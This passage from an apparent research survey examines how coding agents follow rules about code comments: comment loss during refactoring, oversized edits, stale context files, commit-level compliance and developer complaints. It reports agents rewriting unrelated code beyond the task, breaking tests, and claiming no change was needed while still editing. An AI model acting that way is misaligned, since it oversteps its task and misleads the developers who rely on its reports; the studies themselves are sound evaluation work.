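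In 64.9% of tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 removed at least one comment that the developers had kept, and in 41.1% it left at least one that they had removed. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna was more cautious about deleting, and its rates were 49.9% and 54.0%. The developers' choice isn't the only reasonable one, so not every mismatch is a mistake. But developers who ask an agent to remove redundant comments also have their own idea of what is redundant, and they can expect it to delete some comments they wanted and leave others they didn't.

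The rule "keep existing comments" requires restraint, but agents often satisfy it by default. An agent that changes one line usually leaves the comments around it alone. Comments are at risk when an agent edits more than it should. In 16.5% of the deletion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol removed everything it was supposed to and then went too far, even though the exact lines were marked. In the logging study, agents changed unrelated code in 40% to 58% of tasks.

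A written request for care may not prevent this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that guidelines calling for conservative edits led to worse results than no guidelines in several categories of unwanted behaviour. It attributes the worse results to the agents having only general-purpose tools, which were too coarse for such edits. If that is right, an agent trying to follow the rule could still delete comments because it replaces more of the file than it needs to.

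## Experiments on existing code: keeping comments, conventions and working lines

A rule to keep existing comments requires the agent to notice and preserve them in any code it changes, whereas a ban on comments applies only to what the agent writes. Project conventions and working code unrelated to the task must also be noticed and left alone.

An agent that rewrites a whole file has to reproduce every comment, so it can accidentally break a rule to keep them. If a file has 20 comments and the model copies each one correctly 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 survive is about 67% (0.98^20). About one rewrite in three would therefore lose or alter at least one comment.

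### Comments lost in refactoring

The most direct measurements of comment loss come from refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files from a public collection of standard algorithms. The files had 50 to 200 lines each and were already tidy. The prompt was "Refactor this code for improved readability." They fed each result back to the model with the same prompt until it had refactored every file five times.

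Files had an average of 1.3 inline comments (comments on the same line as code) at the start and 0.2 after five rounds. Across all 230 files, the total fell from about 300 inline comments to fewer than 50, and most of them disappeared in the first round. Comments on their own lines, which include the documentation above each function, declined more slowly. In one example file from the paper, the first round reduced the comment lines from 35 to 27 and the inline comments from three to none.

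The researchers also repeated the experiment on copies of the files with every comment removed. These copies gained a few inline comments and ended with about 0.2 per file, as did the files that had started with 1.3. Editing therefore seems to have moved each file towards the model's default number of inline comments, regardless of how many the original developers had written. This didn't happen with documentation, since the stripped copies still ended with fewer comment lines than the other files.

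Another version of the prompt asked for better readability "especially with respect to comments" and led to more comment lines than the general prompt, but inline comments stayed rare. In the example file, the first round under this prompt produced 36 comment lines, one more than the original, but removed all three inline comments. This prompt didn't ask for existing comments to be kept, and Peitek and colleagues didn't test one that did.

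Their experiment shows what GPT-5.1 does by default, in a task that arguably gives it reason to tidy up comments. Nobody judged whether the lost comments were useful. Some may have become unnecessary because the model also split the code into smaller named functions, about six per file instead of three. Other models may behave differently. The related GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini writes almost no comments in new code, so a model that comments heavily might well add comments in the same task.

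There is little other direct evidence. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) mentions an earlier study of short Python programs in which models removed or translated comments without being asked. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, describe a bug whose fix was to replace the word `break` with `continue`. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small and now old model, rewrote the condition next to it, moved another statement and reworded the comment explaining what the code was supposed to do, and the result failed the tests. For current coding agents, the closest figures come from a study of cleaning up logging code. Claude Code often deleted comments that the developers had kept, but the agents in that study had been told to delete something.

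By contrast, a comparison of changes by agents and humans in popular Python projects gives no sign that agents strip documentation. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents removed an average of 8.5 lines of multi-line strings, a category that includes docstrings, and humans removed 26.3. Both groups added about 16. The groups may have worked on different kinds of task, and a few very large clean-ups could account for much of the human average.

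A comment can also survive and become wrong. Suppose a developer asks the agent to raise the limit in the `retry_delay` function to 60 seconds because the server's settings have changed:

```diff
     # The server closes idle connections after 30 seconds.
-    if delay > 30:
-        delay = 30
+    if delay > 60:
+        delay = 60
```

An agent that follows a rule to leave existing comments alone can leave a comment that its own edit has made false, so the rule needs an exception for such comments. The comment may be in a different file from the one being edited. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) examines comments in the Linux kernel that mention a function in a distant file and become outdated when somebody changes that function. Researchers have studied outdated comments for years, but mostly as a problem that human developers cause. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui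 and Nguyen, 2025), for example, defines the problem as developers changing code and neglecting the comment. How often coding agents do the same is largely unmeasured.

### Edits larger than the task needs

The evidence on the size of edits is much better, and size matters because every extra line a model rewrites may have a comment attached. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions. The smallest possible fix was therefore known, since it only had to undo those bugs. It changed a single token in half of the functions and never touched more than two lines.

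Many models changed far more than that. One function had an off-by-one error in a boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of which checked, converted or cleaned up the input, though the one-line fix passed the same tests. The models that solved this problem in all five attempts typically added between two lines and 60, depending on the model.

To compare models, the researchers counted how many tokens a model had to insert, delete or replace to get from the broken function to its own version, and divided by the length of the longer version. They then subtracted the same figure for the smallest fix:

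excess edit = (share of tokens the model changed) − (share of tokens the smallest fix changed)

If a function has 100 tokens, the fix needs to change one and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average over 50 combinations of models and settings was 0.195, so a typical working repair changed about a fifth of the function beyond what the fix needed. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had an excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. A person reviewed 100 of the largest edits and found unnecessary changes in 82% of those that could be classified. The others were legitimate alternative fixes.

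The models made their largest edits on bugs in slice bounds, which select part of a list. They also fixed these bugs most often, so difficulty doesn't explain the large edits. The models tended to add general safety checks or solve the whole problem again in their own way.

When the request also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell by a third, to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations. GPT-5.5's excess fell to 0.159. The share of bugs fixed also rose by 2.3 percentage points. This is more encouraging than the result for coding agents, where guidelines calling for conservative edits made several kinds of unwanted behaviour worse. But the instruction came right next to the request and applied to one function of about ten lines, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent follows a rule it read forty edits earlier.

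Training may be part of the cause, because a reward for passing tests alone does not discourage unnecessary changes to existing code. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on similar repairs. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, its average excess was 0.189. When the reward also depended on keeping the edit small, the excess was 0.050, and the model fixed no fewer bugs.

These results don't measure comment loss, because the researchers removed all comments before comparing the versions. The edit measure in *PAFT* ignores comments too. An agent could delete every comment in a function and still get a perfect score on either measure.

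Agents that write too much may also leave old code in place. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined solutions by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to a widely used set of real bugs. In 29.0% of the solutions that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developers removed in their own fix and added a condition or bypass around it. Any comment on the old code would probably remain after such an edit, but it would describe a path that the program no longer always takes.

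### When the context file contradicts the code

Preserving a project's conventions is harder when the context file specifies different ones, as happens when a team changes how it writes code and forgets to update the file. Treude and Baltes (2026) call this context rot in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. They checked 356 public projects and flagged context files in 23% of them for referring to code that no longer exists.

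Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when the context file conflicts with the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules that consistently followed one set of conventions while the context file specified another. For example, the file might specify `print` for reporting messages while every module used Python's logging system. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, and the request didn't mention conventions. The study covered 16 kinds of choice, each tested in both directions, so in other projects the file specified logging and the code used `print`. This meant that a model's own preference couldn't produce the overall result.

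The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Both models are much newer than those in most studies of rule-following. Each agent completed every project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the developer's personal context file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

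Without that sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the context file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. The table shows how the sentence changed the results.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
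| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed the contradiction and followed the instruction file anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs it also converted existing code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines across nine files. In 17 of those 20 runs, the project's original tests then failed. For instance, it replaced a data type that one project's tests needed to import.

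These results suggest that agents treat written rules as more than weak suggestions. Agents usually followed the rule despite examples of the opposite convention in the project, including in files they had just read. They also seem to have followed it against their models' preferences. The rule must have conflicted with the model's preference in about half of the cases. Even if agents followed the rule every time it matched that preference, they must have followed it in about 80% of the other cases to reach 90.1% overall. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when the standard led to worse code.

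Older models may partly explain why Claude Code left out more than a third of the `// @tracked` markers, but the rules also differed in kind. An agent that reports a message has to choose between `print` and logging, which take the same effort, so the rule only settles a choice it must make anyway, whereas it can write a function without considering a marker at all. The sessions in Xu and Wu's study were also short, with four or five choices each, so they could show little decline. A comment rule lies somewhere between the two kinds, because leaving out a comment takes no effort, but nothing in the task forces the agent to decide whether to write one.

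Claude Code followed the file less than half the time when choosing how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration. A wrong choice about money can produce wrong totals, so the agent may have given more weight to the code where a mistake would do harm.

Xu and Wu explain the results by the instruction hierarchy, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code only as tool output. The extra sentence's success fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that agents follow whichever instruction addresses the case most specifically. Xu and Wu didn't test the sentence somewhere with lower authority, such as a code comment, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

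The extra sentence is easy to add, and it worked for both agents without anyone having to find the outdated line first. It suits projects where the code is right and the file is wrong, the only situation the study tested. Developers often write comment rules for the opposite situation, such as when a project is full of needless comments, some of them from the agent's own earlier sessions, and the file says "no comments except where the reason is not obvious". An agent with the extra sentence will probably follow the code and keep commenting. A developer who uses it would need to exempt any rule that is meant to change how the project looks.

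The 20 rewrites also make it more plausible that an agent told only "no comments" would delete existing comments. The feature request given to Codex CLI didn't include converting old code, and an instruction such as "report messages with `print`" doesn't clearly include it either.

### Agents that say they are finished and keep editing

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop once they see nothing left to improve, by asking them to refactor the same code ten times in a row. A language model played the developer and could only ask for more refactoring, without saying what to change or why. The code consisted of 50 short, clean Java programs for standard algorithms and ten larger student projects with high grades. Five models worked on all of it in Codex or Claude Code.

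Only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit. Standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn and changed little after that. The table shows the results on the algorithm programs. The middle column gives the number of lines changed before the agent's first turn without an edit, as a multiple of the program's original length.

| Model | Lines changed before first stop | Claims to be finished that came with an edit |
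|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 × | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 × | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 × | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.5 × | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 × | 16.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but it started again at the next request and made further changes totaling 6.7 times the code's original length. On the student projects, 71.7% of the turns in which it claimed no change was needed also contained an edit.

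That last figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers found the claims by searching the agents' reasoning and replies for certain phrases. They tested the search by assuming that a turn with a real claim has no edit, and by that standard 72% of the flagged turns were correct. The search flagged 430 of the 454 turns without an edit, which implies about 597 flagged turns in total, about 167 of them with edits. The paper counts those 167 turns as search errors in one part and as contradictions by the agent in another. Some may be neither, since an agent can rename a variable and then truthfully write "no further changes are needed".

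The low rates for the GPT models don't show that their words match their actions either. GPT-5.4 edited every algorithm program on every turn before the tenth, so any claim to be finished in those turns must have come with an edit. Its 16.0% rate probably means it seldom made such a claim.

The number of edits doesn't depend on the phrase search, and it shows that agents do little to restrain themselves when a user keeps asking. Jiang and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, a tendency to please the user even when the work suffers. But the user asked for refactoring in every turn, and the agent had no standing rule about when to stop. An agent that prioritizes the latest request would behave the same way. For a developer who wants to protect existing comments, the cause matters less than the amount of rewriting.

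What an agent says about a rule is poor evidence of what it did to the code, so a developer who wants to know whether the comments survived has to check the files. In the `// @tracked` experiment, the agent often broke the rule even after acknowledging it. Claude Code described the conflict in Xu and Wu's projects correctly, then wrote code that didn't match the project. Codex CLI didn't mention the conflict in 18 of the 20 runs in which it rewrote existing code.

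## Evidence from use: public commits, developer reports and tool makers' documents

In ordinary use, developers write rules for their own reasons and give the agent whatever work comes up, whereas in an experiment the researcher picks both the rule and the task. Many projects on GitHub publish both their context file and the agent's commits (saved sets of changes), so researchers can compare what the file required with the changes the agent made.

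### Real rules checked against real commits

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, made this comparison for 268 projects that used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. They matched each of 621 versions of context files to the commits that agents made while it was in force, using 6,541 commits in total. The median commit changed only one file. The commits come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. Another study's selection from AIDev runs from December 2024 to July 2025, so most of these agents probably used models that are now well over a year old.

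A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files, but most of them couldn't be checked:

| Requirement | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 |
| States the rule directly | 10,324 |
| Describes something concrete that an agent can do | 8,726 |
| Leaves evidence in the files or the commit | 6,552 |
| Has a checking script that passed validation | 4,123 |
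| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 |

The results therefore cover about one candidate instruction in seven. "Run the linter" is excluded because the files don't show whether the agent ran it. A rule such as "no comments except where the reason is not obvious" would probably be excluded too, because a simple script can't judge what is obvious. A ban on comments or a docstring requirement could be included. Voria and colleagues quote no rules about code comments and report no separate result for them, so their study offers only indirect evidence about comment rules, from similar rules such as naming conventions.

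To produce the checking scripts, they had a small code model write ten candidate scripts and ten test cases for each instruction. Each test case was a pair of made-up commits, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. They accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and at least one other script agreed with it on most of them. The accepted scripts produced 18,594 verdicts on real commits.

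On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. Few individual rules were close to that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the rules, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the remaining 8.3%. The next table gives the averages for the larger categories.

| Category | Rules checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
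| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |

Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing, and this was the only difference between categories that held up when the researchers left out rules with little evidence. The low figure for development process, which includes commit formats and branching, is less certain, because only 14 of its 50 rules had three or more applicable commits.

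Compliance averaged 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained among rules with more evidence. However, the files written for the three agents contained different instructions, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

Some of Copilot's lead could also come from making smaller changes rather than from following rules more carefully. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median pull request in the same collection had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 76 for Copilot. A larger change gives an agent more chances to break a rule. However, a pull request can contain several commits, so the size difference may be smaller for individual commits, which Voria and colleagues measured.

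### Why rules seem to be followed always or never

Some of the always-or-never pattern comes from small samples. The median rule had three applicable commits, and 540 rules had exactly one, so the compliance rate for those 540 could only be 0% or 100%. If agents do follow each rule either always or never, a developer could try a rule a few times and know whether to rely on it.

If agents followed every rule 60% of the time, independently in each commit, 28% of rules with three applicable commits would show a rate of 0% or 100% by chance. With five commits, 9% would. But among the rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were at 0% or 100%, so small numbers of commits can't explain most of the pattern.

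Because of the scoring, the 37.3% may also include rules that agents followed often, but not for every function. Each commit gets a single pass or fail for each rule, so one wrong method name can fail the whole commit. In the `// @tracked` experiment, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of its functions. At that rate, a commit with ten functions would pass this kind of check about 1% of the time, and the rule would probably be recorded as never followed.

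The scripts also received each changed file in full, before and after the commit, but no list of the changed lines. According to Voria and colleagues, they therefore judged such rules by the final state of the file. Suppose a project bans comments, and an agent fixes a bug in an old file that already has 40 of them. Even if the agent adds none, the script records a violation, and does so again after every later commit to that file. The error can also favour the agent. If a rule requires a licence notice at the top of each file and a developer added the notices years ago, the agent passes every time without doing anything. Both cases repeat the same verdict, which adds to the "always" and "never" groups.

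Faulty scripts have a similar effect. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. If a context file says to name test files after the module, "for example `test_parser.py`", such a script might require a file with exactly that name, and almost every commit would fail.

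Other scripts passed commits too easily. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% reported compliance for a commit that touched no relevant file. The researchers tried to exclude such commits, but their filter relied mostly on file extensions. A script for a rule about database code in Python would still check a change to an unrelated Python file and credit the agent with compliance.

If the same share of scripts was wrong among the 2,053 used, about 590 rules had a faulty check. If all of those checks wrongly reported violations, about three quarters of the 766 "never" rules would be misclassified. If they all wrongly reported compliance, more than half of the 1,116 "always" rules would be. Neither extreme is likely, but the true average could be well above or below 59.8%. In their discussion, Voria and colleagues treat the reported violations as a minimum. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that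 overly strict scripts can overstate violations and that they can't calculate the net effect, which is the safer reading.

There was also no comparison without the rule. Some of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

This design can't show whether compliance declines within a session. A commit contains the finished code, but not the order in which the agent wrote it, and the data don't link commits to sessions. If an agent followed a rule for its first ten functions and broke it for the next ten, the commit would count only as a failure. An agent or developer may also have corrected violations before the commit, and a lot of code is never committed. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected from volunteers, 44.3% of agent-written code survived into commits in the first release of the data, and 59.4% in a larger release from September 2026.

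### How much agents comment in public projects

Kraishan measured the share of added lines that were comments in 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, but did not check whether the projects had rules about comments. The median share was 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor. It was zero for Codex, Devin (made by Cognition) and humans, so at least half of the pull requests from each added no comment lines.

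Larger changes are more likely to contain at least one comment, which may explain part of the figure for Claude Code. Size doesn't explain Copilot's figure, because the median Copilot pull request was only slightly larger than the median Codex one (76 changed lines against 63). Codex's low figure might come from its harness, since an older Codex prompt forbade inline comments unless the user asked for them, but it could equally come from the model.

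These shares are much lower than the 22.7% average across 14 models in the single-response experiments, but that figure counts tokens and includes docstrings, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even for Claude Code, a typical pull request had about one comment line in every 13 added lines. Developers may have removed comments before opening the pull request, or the agents may have adapted to the surrounding code. All of this work dates from before August 2025.

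So a comment rule had something to correct in code from Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, at least for a team that wanted the agent's code to resemble its own. A typical change by Codex or Devin would have complied with a ban on comments whether or not the project had such a rule.

### Context files keep gaining rules

The agent also has to follow the comment rule alongside a growing number of other instructions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of context files in 1,867 GitHub projects. Over a file's life, the number of instructions grew by 226% on average. At that rate, a file that began with 12 instructions would end with about 39, the number in the median file. Apart from mass rewrites, each commit added 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

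Developers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of removals (67.2%) happened in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first rewrite and found that they then grew again, by 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

The chance that a developer would delete a particular instruction also fell with its age, halving about every three commits. If that chance starts at 6% per commit, the instruction has only about a one-in-four chance of ever being deleted. Chakrabarti estimates that developers would never individually delete 74.5% of instructions.

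The proposed explanation is that people forget why they added a rule. Adding one is easy, but a developer who doesn't know its purpose can't tell whether deleting it will bring an old problem back. If developers mostly deleted outdated rules, older rules should be more likely to be deleted, but they were less likely to be. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This evidence is only correlational, and some old rules may survive because they are still useful. For example, a comment rule remains useful as long as it keeps an agent from reverting to its default behavior.

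Chakrabarti then tested whether recording the reasons would help. In each trial, a model maintained a prompt for another model and tried to work out hidden requirements from reports of failures. In one condition, it could attach notes explaining why it had added each instruction. The next maintainer saw these notes, but the model doing the task didn't. After 51 rounds, prompts without notes had 211.3% more instructions than necessary, while prompts with notes had 1.4% more.

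However, both versions met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not measurably reduce compliance, although the paper warns that prompts grow "until agents become non-functional". The ideal prompts in these trials had only about two instructions, so even the bloated ones were short, and the result is weak evidence about a file with 100 rules.

A smaller test used context files from 11 real projects whose maintainers had rewritten them. Judge models scored how well an agent followed 680 combinations of a task and an instruction under different versions of the file:

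| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without notes | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with notes | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is the relative increase from 37.5%, the result after the rewrite, to 44.2%. The gain over the original, unpruned file is only 2.1 percentage points. Cutting three quarters of a file seems to have made compliance worse, perhaps because the cuts included rules the agent needed. This fits the marker experiment, in which a longer file didn't make the agent follow one prominent rule less often. Shortening a context file to make a comment rule stand out probably won't help much by itself, and it's worth checking that the rule is still in the shortened file.

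### What developers complain about

Session logs can show when a developer notices a broken rule. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The most common problem was an agent breaking an explicit constraint, which occurred in 38.3% of 16,118 such episodes. For example, agents added checks to a script that was supposed to stay minimal and turned a small database change into a full migration.

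The 38.3% is a share of complaints, not a violation rate, because the study doesn't count the times an agent followed a constraint. Agents built into code editors drew 0.132 complaints per user message, and 32.3% of those complaints involved a broken constraint. Command-line agents such as Claude Code drew 0.051 complaints per message, and 49.5% involved a broken constraint. That works out to about four complaints about broken constraints per 100 user messages in editors and two or three in command-line tools. The share is higher for command-line agents mainly because other complaints are rarer there.

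Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of problems per user turn fell, while the share of those problems that involved broken constraints rose. The share could have risen without agents becoming worse at following rules, because faulty code and wrong diagnoses may have declined faster, or developers may have written more rules that an agent could break.

The logs also give little evidence of why agents break constraints. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7% of the violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. But they use this label when no more specific cause fits, so it mostly restates that the agent broke the constraint. They attribute 4.9% to a default that overrode the developer's preference. GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, so these figures can't establish how often defaults cause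 violations.

The study probably underrepresents problems with comments, because it only includes problems that a developer mentioned to the agent, and deleting a needless comment is often quicker than arguing about it. *Wink* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it draws its categories, which include ignored constraints and unrequested changes, from sessions that users had marked with "Dislike".

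Bug reports describe single cases in more detail. In *Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments*, a developer describes using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 in the code editor Cursor. The developer had written a general rule against redundant comments, added two project rules with examples, and repeated the guidance in a design document. The agent still put the comment "Method to update color based on distraction level" above the method `updateBasedOnDistractionLevel`. The developer also reports that Cursor tends to delete comments the developer wrote, although the rules forbid that too.

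Some of the comments in the quoted code may not break the project's rules. One of the rules, which runs to dozens of lines, also asks for comments, including header blocks for classes and comments on public interfaces. An agent could take this as a reason to describe a method. Other comments, such as "... existing methods", stand in for code that the model left out and may be notation for the editor rather than comments meant for the finished file. But the second method in the example is private, so the request for comments on public interfaces does not cover the comment above it, "Helper method to determine color".

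Users also complain about agents creating documentation files that nobody asked for. In the forum thread *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, users report that project rules don't stop this. One writes that a rule only makes the agent delete the file after creating it, so the tokens are still wasted. Another thread, *Claude models WITH CURSOR constantly (& wastefully) generate .md docs files*, describes the problem as particular to Claude models. Two agents also created unrequested documentation files in the Harness-IF benchmark.

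Reports like these can establish that a failure happened with a certain model, harness and set of rules, and they can give researchers something to test. They can't show how common the failure is, since developers whose agents follow the rules have little reason to post. They also rarely rule out simpler causes, such as a rule that never reached the model. They go out of date quickly as models change, so a complaint about Claude 3.7 is not evidence about Claude Fable 5.2.

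### Small trials by developers

Some developers run their own trials. Umans' *Can coding agents actually follow your codebase's rules?* describes a trial of nine combinations of model and harness. Each agent had to write tests for the same 431 lines of Python. The project's AGENTS.md included the rule "Comment only with `# Given`, `# When`, `# Then`", which are labels for a test's starting conditions, action and expected result.

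| Model | In its maker's harness | In Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex-Max (two settings) | 100% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the share of tests with the required comments. Umans concludes that models respected the project's rules better in their makers' own harnesses than in Cursor. But for the comment rule, the harness made no difference to the three models tested in both. Gemini ignored the rule, and the other two followed it.

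Each combination ran only once, and the number of tests ranged from four to 57, so the percentages are less reliable than they look. The measure records whether the three labels were present, but not whether the agent left out all other comments, which is the half of the rule that developers' complaints are about. The agents could also see existing tests and had instructions to follow the existing style, so they may have copied the labels from the code.

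The same AGENTS.md told agents to keep shared test set-up code in a central file. Only one of the nine runs put any of its new set-up code there, and it moved only one of three pieces. The agents almost always wrote the comments that AGENTS.md required but mostly ignored this rule. That is closer to the always-or-never pattern in public commits than to a general tendency to follow or ignore the whole file.

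Inferal's *Why AI Agents Ignore Your Instructions* tested rules about commits, using a Claude Sonnet model and nine or ten runs per version of the instructions. With the company's usual files, the agent began its commit message in the required format in 30% of runs. With a file of only three rules, it did so in every run. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. But the agent kept to one problem per commit in only 44% of runs with the short file, compared with 100% with the usual files.

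Another requirement was to use the company's own version of a command. Compliance was higher when the most important rules were at the top, at four of nine runs (44%) compared with two of ten (20%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

In a later test, the prompt asked the agent to break several rules, and Claude recognised the violations in every run. Inferal concludes that the model knows the rules but doesn't think to apply them during ordinary work. This is plausible and consistent with the marker experiment, in which agents acknowledged a rule and then broke it. However, the two tests differed in more than the request. In the usual set-up, CLAUDE.md only referred to AGENTS.md, so in some of the failed runs Claude may never have opened the file containing the rules.

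A company may not know that an agent is breaking a style rule. *A style rule with no exit code*, by rulestack, describes a business run by a Claude Code session. The owner had asked for reports that explain each internal term in plain language. The agent received a written guide, but the owner had to repeat the request 68 days later. The business then built an automatic check, which found 11 unexplained terms in a three-line draft. This rule applied to reports, not code, but violations of a rule against needless comments also go unnoticed unless someone reads the output with the rule in mind.

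### How binding a context file is, according to Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all put rules about comments into their own harness prompts, evidently because they have seen models comment more than users want. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that Claude tries to follow CLAUDE.md, but that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance", especially if the instructions are vague or conflict. If an organisation installs an instruction file on all of its employees' computers, developers can't exclude it through the usual setting, but the model can still fail to follow it. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time.

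The documentation gives no compliance rates, but it advises developers to write rules that are "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". By that standard, a ban on comments is a better rule than "avoid unnecessary comments", but many developers want the latter, and making it more concrete can change what it means. "At most one comment per function" is easy to check, but it permits a useless comment in every function and forbids a second useful one.

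If a developer's personal file conflicts with the project's file, the order of the files doesn't settle which rule applies, because Anthropic states that Claude may follow either one. For example, if the personal file bans comments and the project's file requires docstrings, the result could differ from session to session. Claude Code's built-in guidance can also conflict with the project's rules. For commits and pull requests, the documentation describes settings that remove or replace that guidance.

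Some of this advice probably contributes to the growth that Chakrabarti measured. Anthropic recommends adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a code review finds something Claude should have known, or when a developer retypes a correction from the last session. Claude Code can also save corrections in its own notes, which it loads at the start of later sessions. "Stop adding comments" could therefore end up in the project's file, the developer's personal file and the agent's notes, each in slightly different words.

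The documentation recommends removing outdated or conflicting instructions from time to time, and Claude Code has commands that look for them. One searches for rules written for older models, among other problems. Another suggests cuts to long files but keeps reasons, known pitfalls and conventions that differ from the tool's defaults. This second command should keep a comment rule that goes against the model's habits, but it might suggest cutting one that only repeats what the model already does.

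Chakrabarti ends by asking why prompts don't have comments yet, but Claude Code supports them in CLAUDE.md. It removes HTML comments from the file before the text reaches the model, so a developer can write the reason for a rule next to it without using any of the context window. An agent that later opens the file to edit it can see the comments.

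## Why a trained habit can outlast a written rule

A needless comment in an agent's tenth edit could have several causes. Training may have given the model a commenting habit that a written rule only partly suppresses. The agent may be copying the comments in its own earlier edits. The rule may have lost influence as the session grew, or disappeared when the harness summarised the history. The code looks the same in every case, so only experiments can separate the causes. Few have done so for comments, and much of the evidence comes from other behaviour.

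### Commented code in the training data

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token in a huge amount of existing code. If programmers often put a short descriptive comment above a loop, the model learns to do the same. A rule in the context file can make such a comment less likely in one session, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Code Needs Comments*, measured the comments in StarCoder's training data, a large collection of public code. Comments made up 16.7% of the non-space characters on average across ten languages, and 21.9% in Python. The researchers considered this too little. A comment describes the code next to it in ordinary language, so they expected more comments to help a model turn requests in ordinary language into code.

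The researchers used GPT-4 to add comments to about 4,400 code samples, trained a small Code Llama model on them, and had that model comment millions of Python files. A program copied the original code line by line, so the model could only add comments. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on different versions of the files and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It solved 16.5% of the problems after training on files without comments, 17.1% with the original comments and 23.2% with the added ones.

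At least some of the added comments were the kind that developers now complain about, such as "import necessary libraries" above three import lines in one of the GPT-4 samples. The added comments raised Code Llama's score on HumanEval by 5.5 percentage points but lowered its score on another test by 1.8. The study shows that developers of code models once had a reason to want more comments, but it doesn't show that the makers of current models also trained on added comments. Song and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained models commented more.

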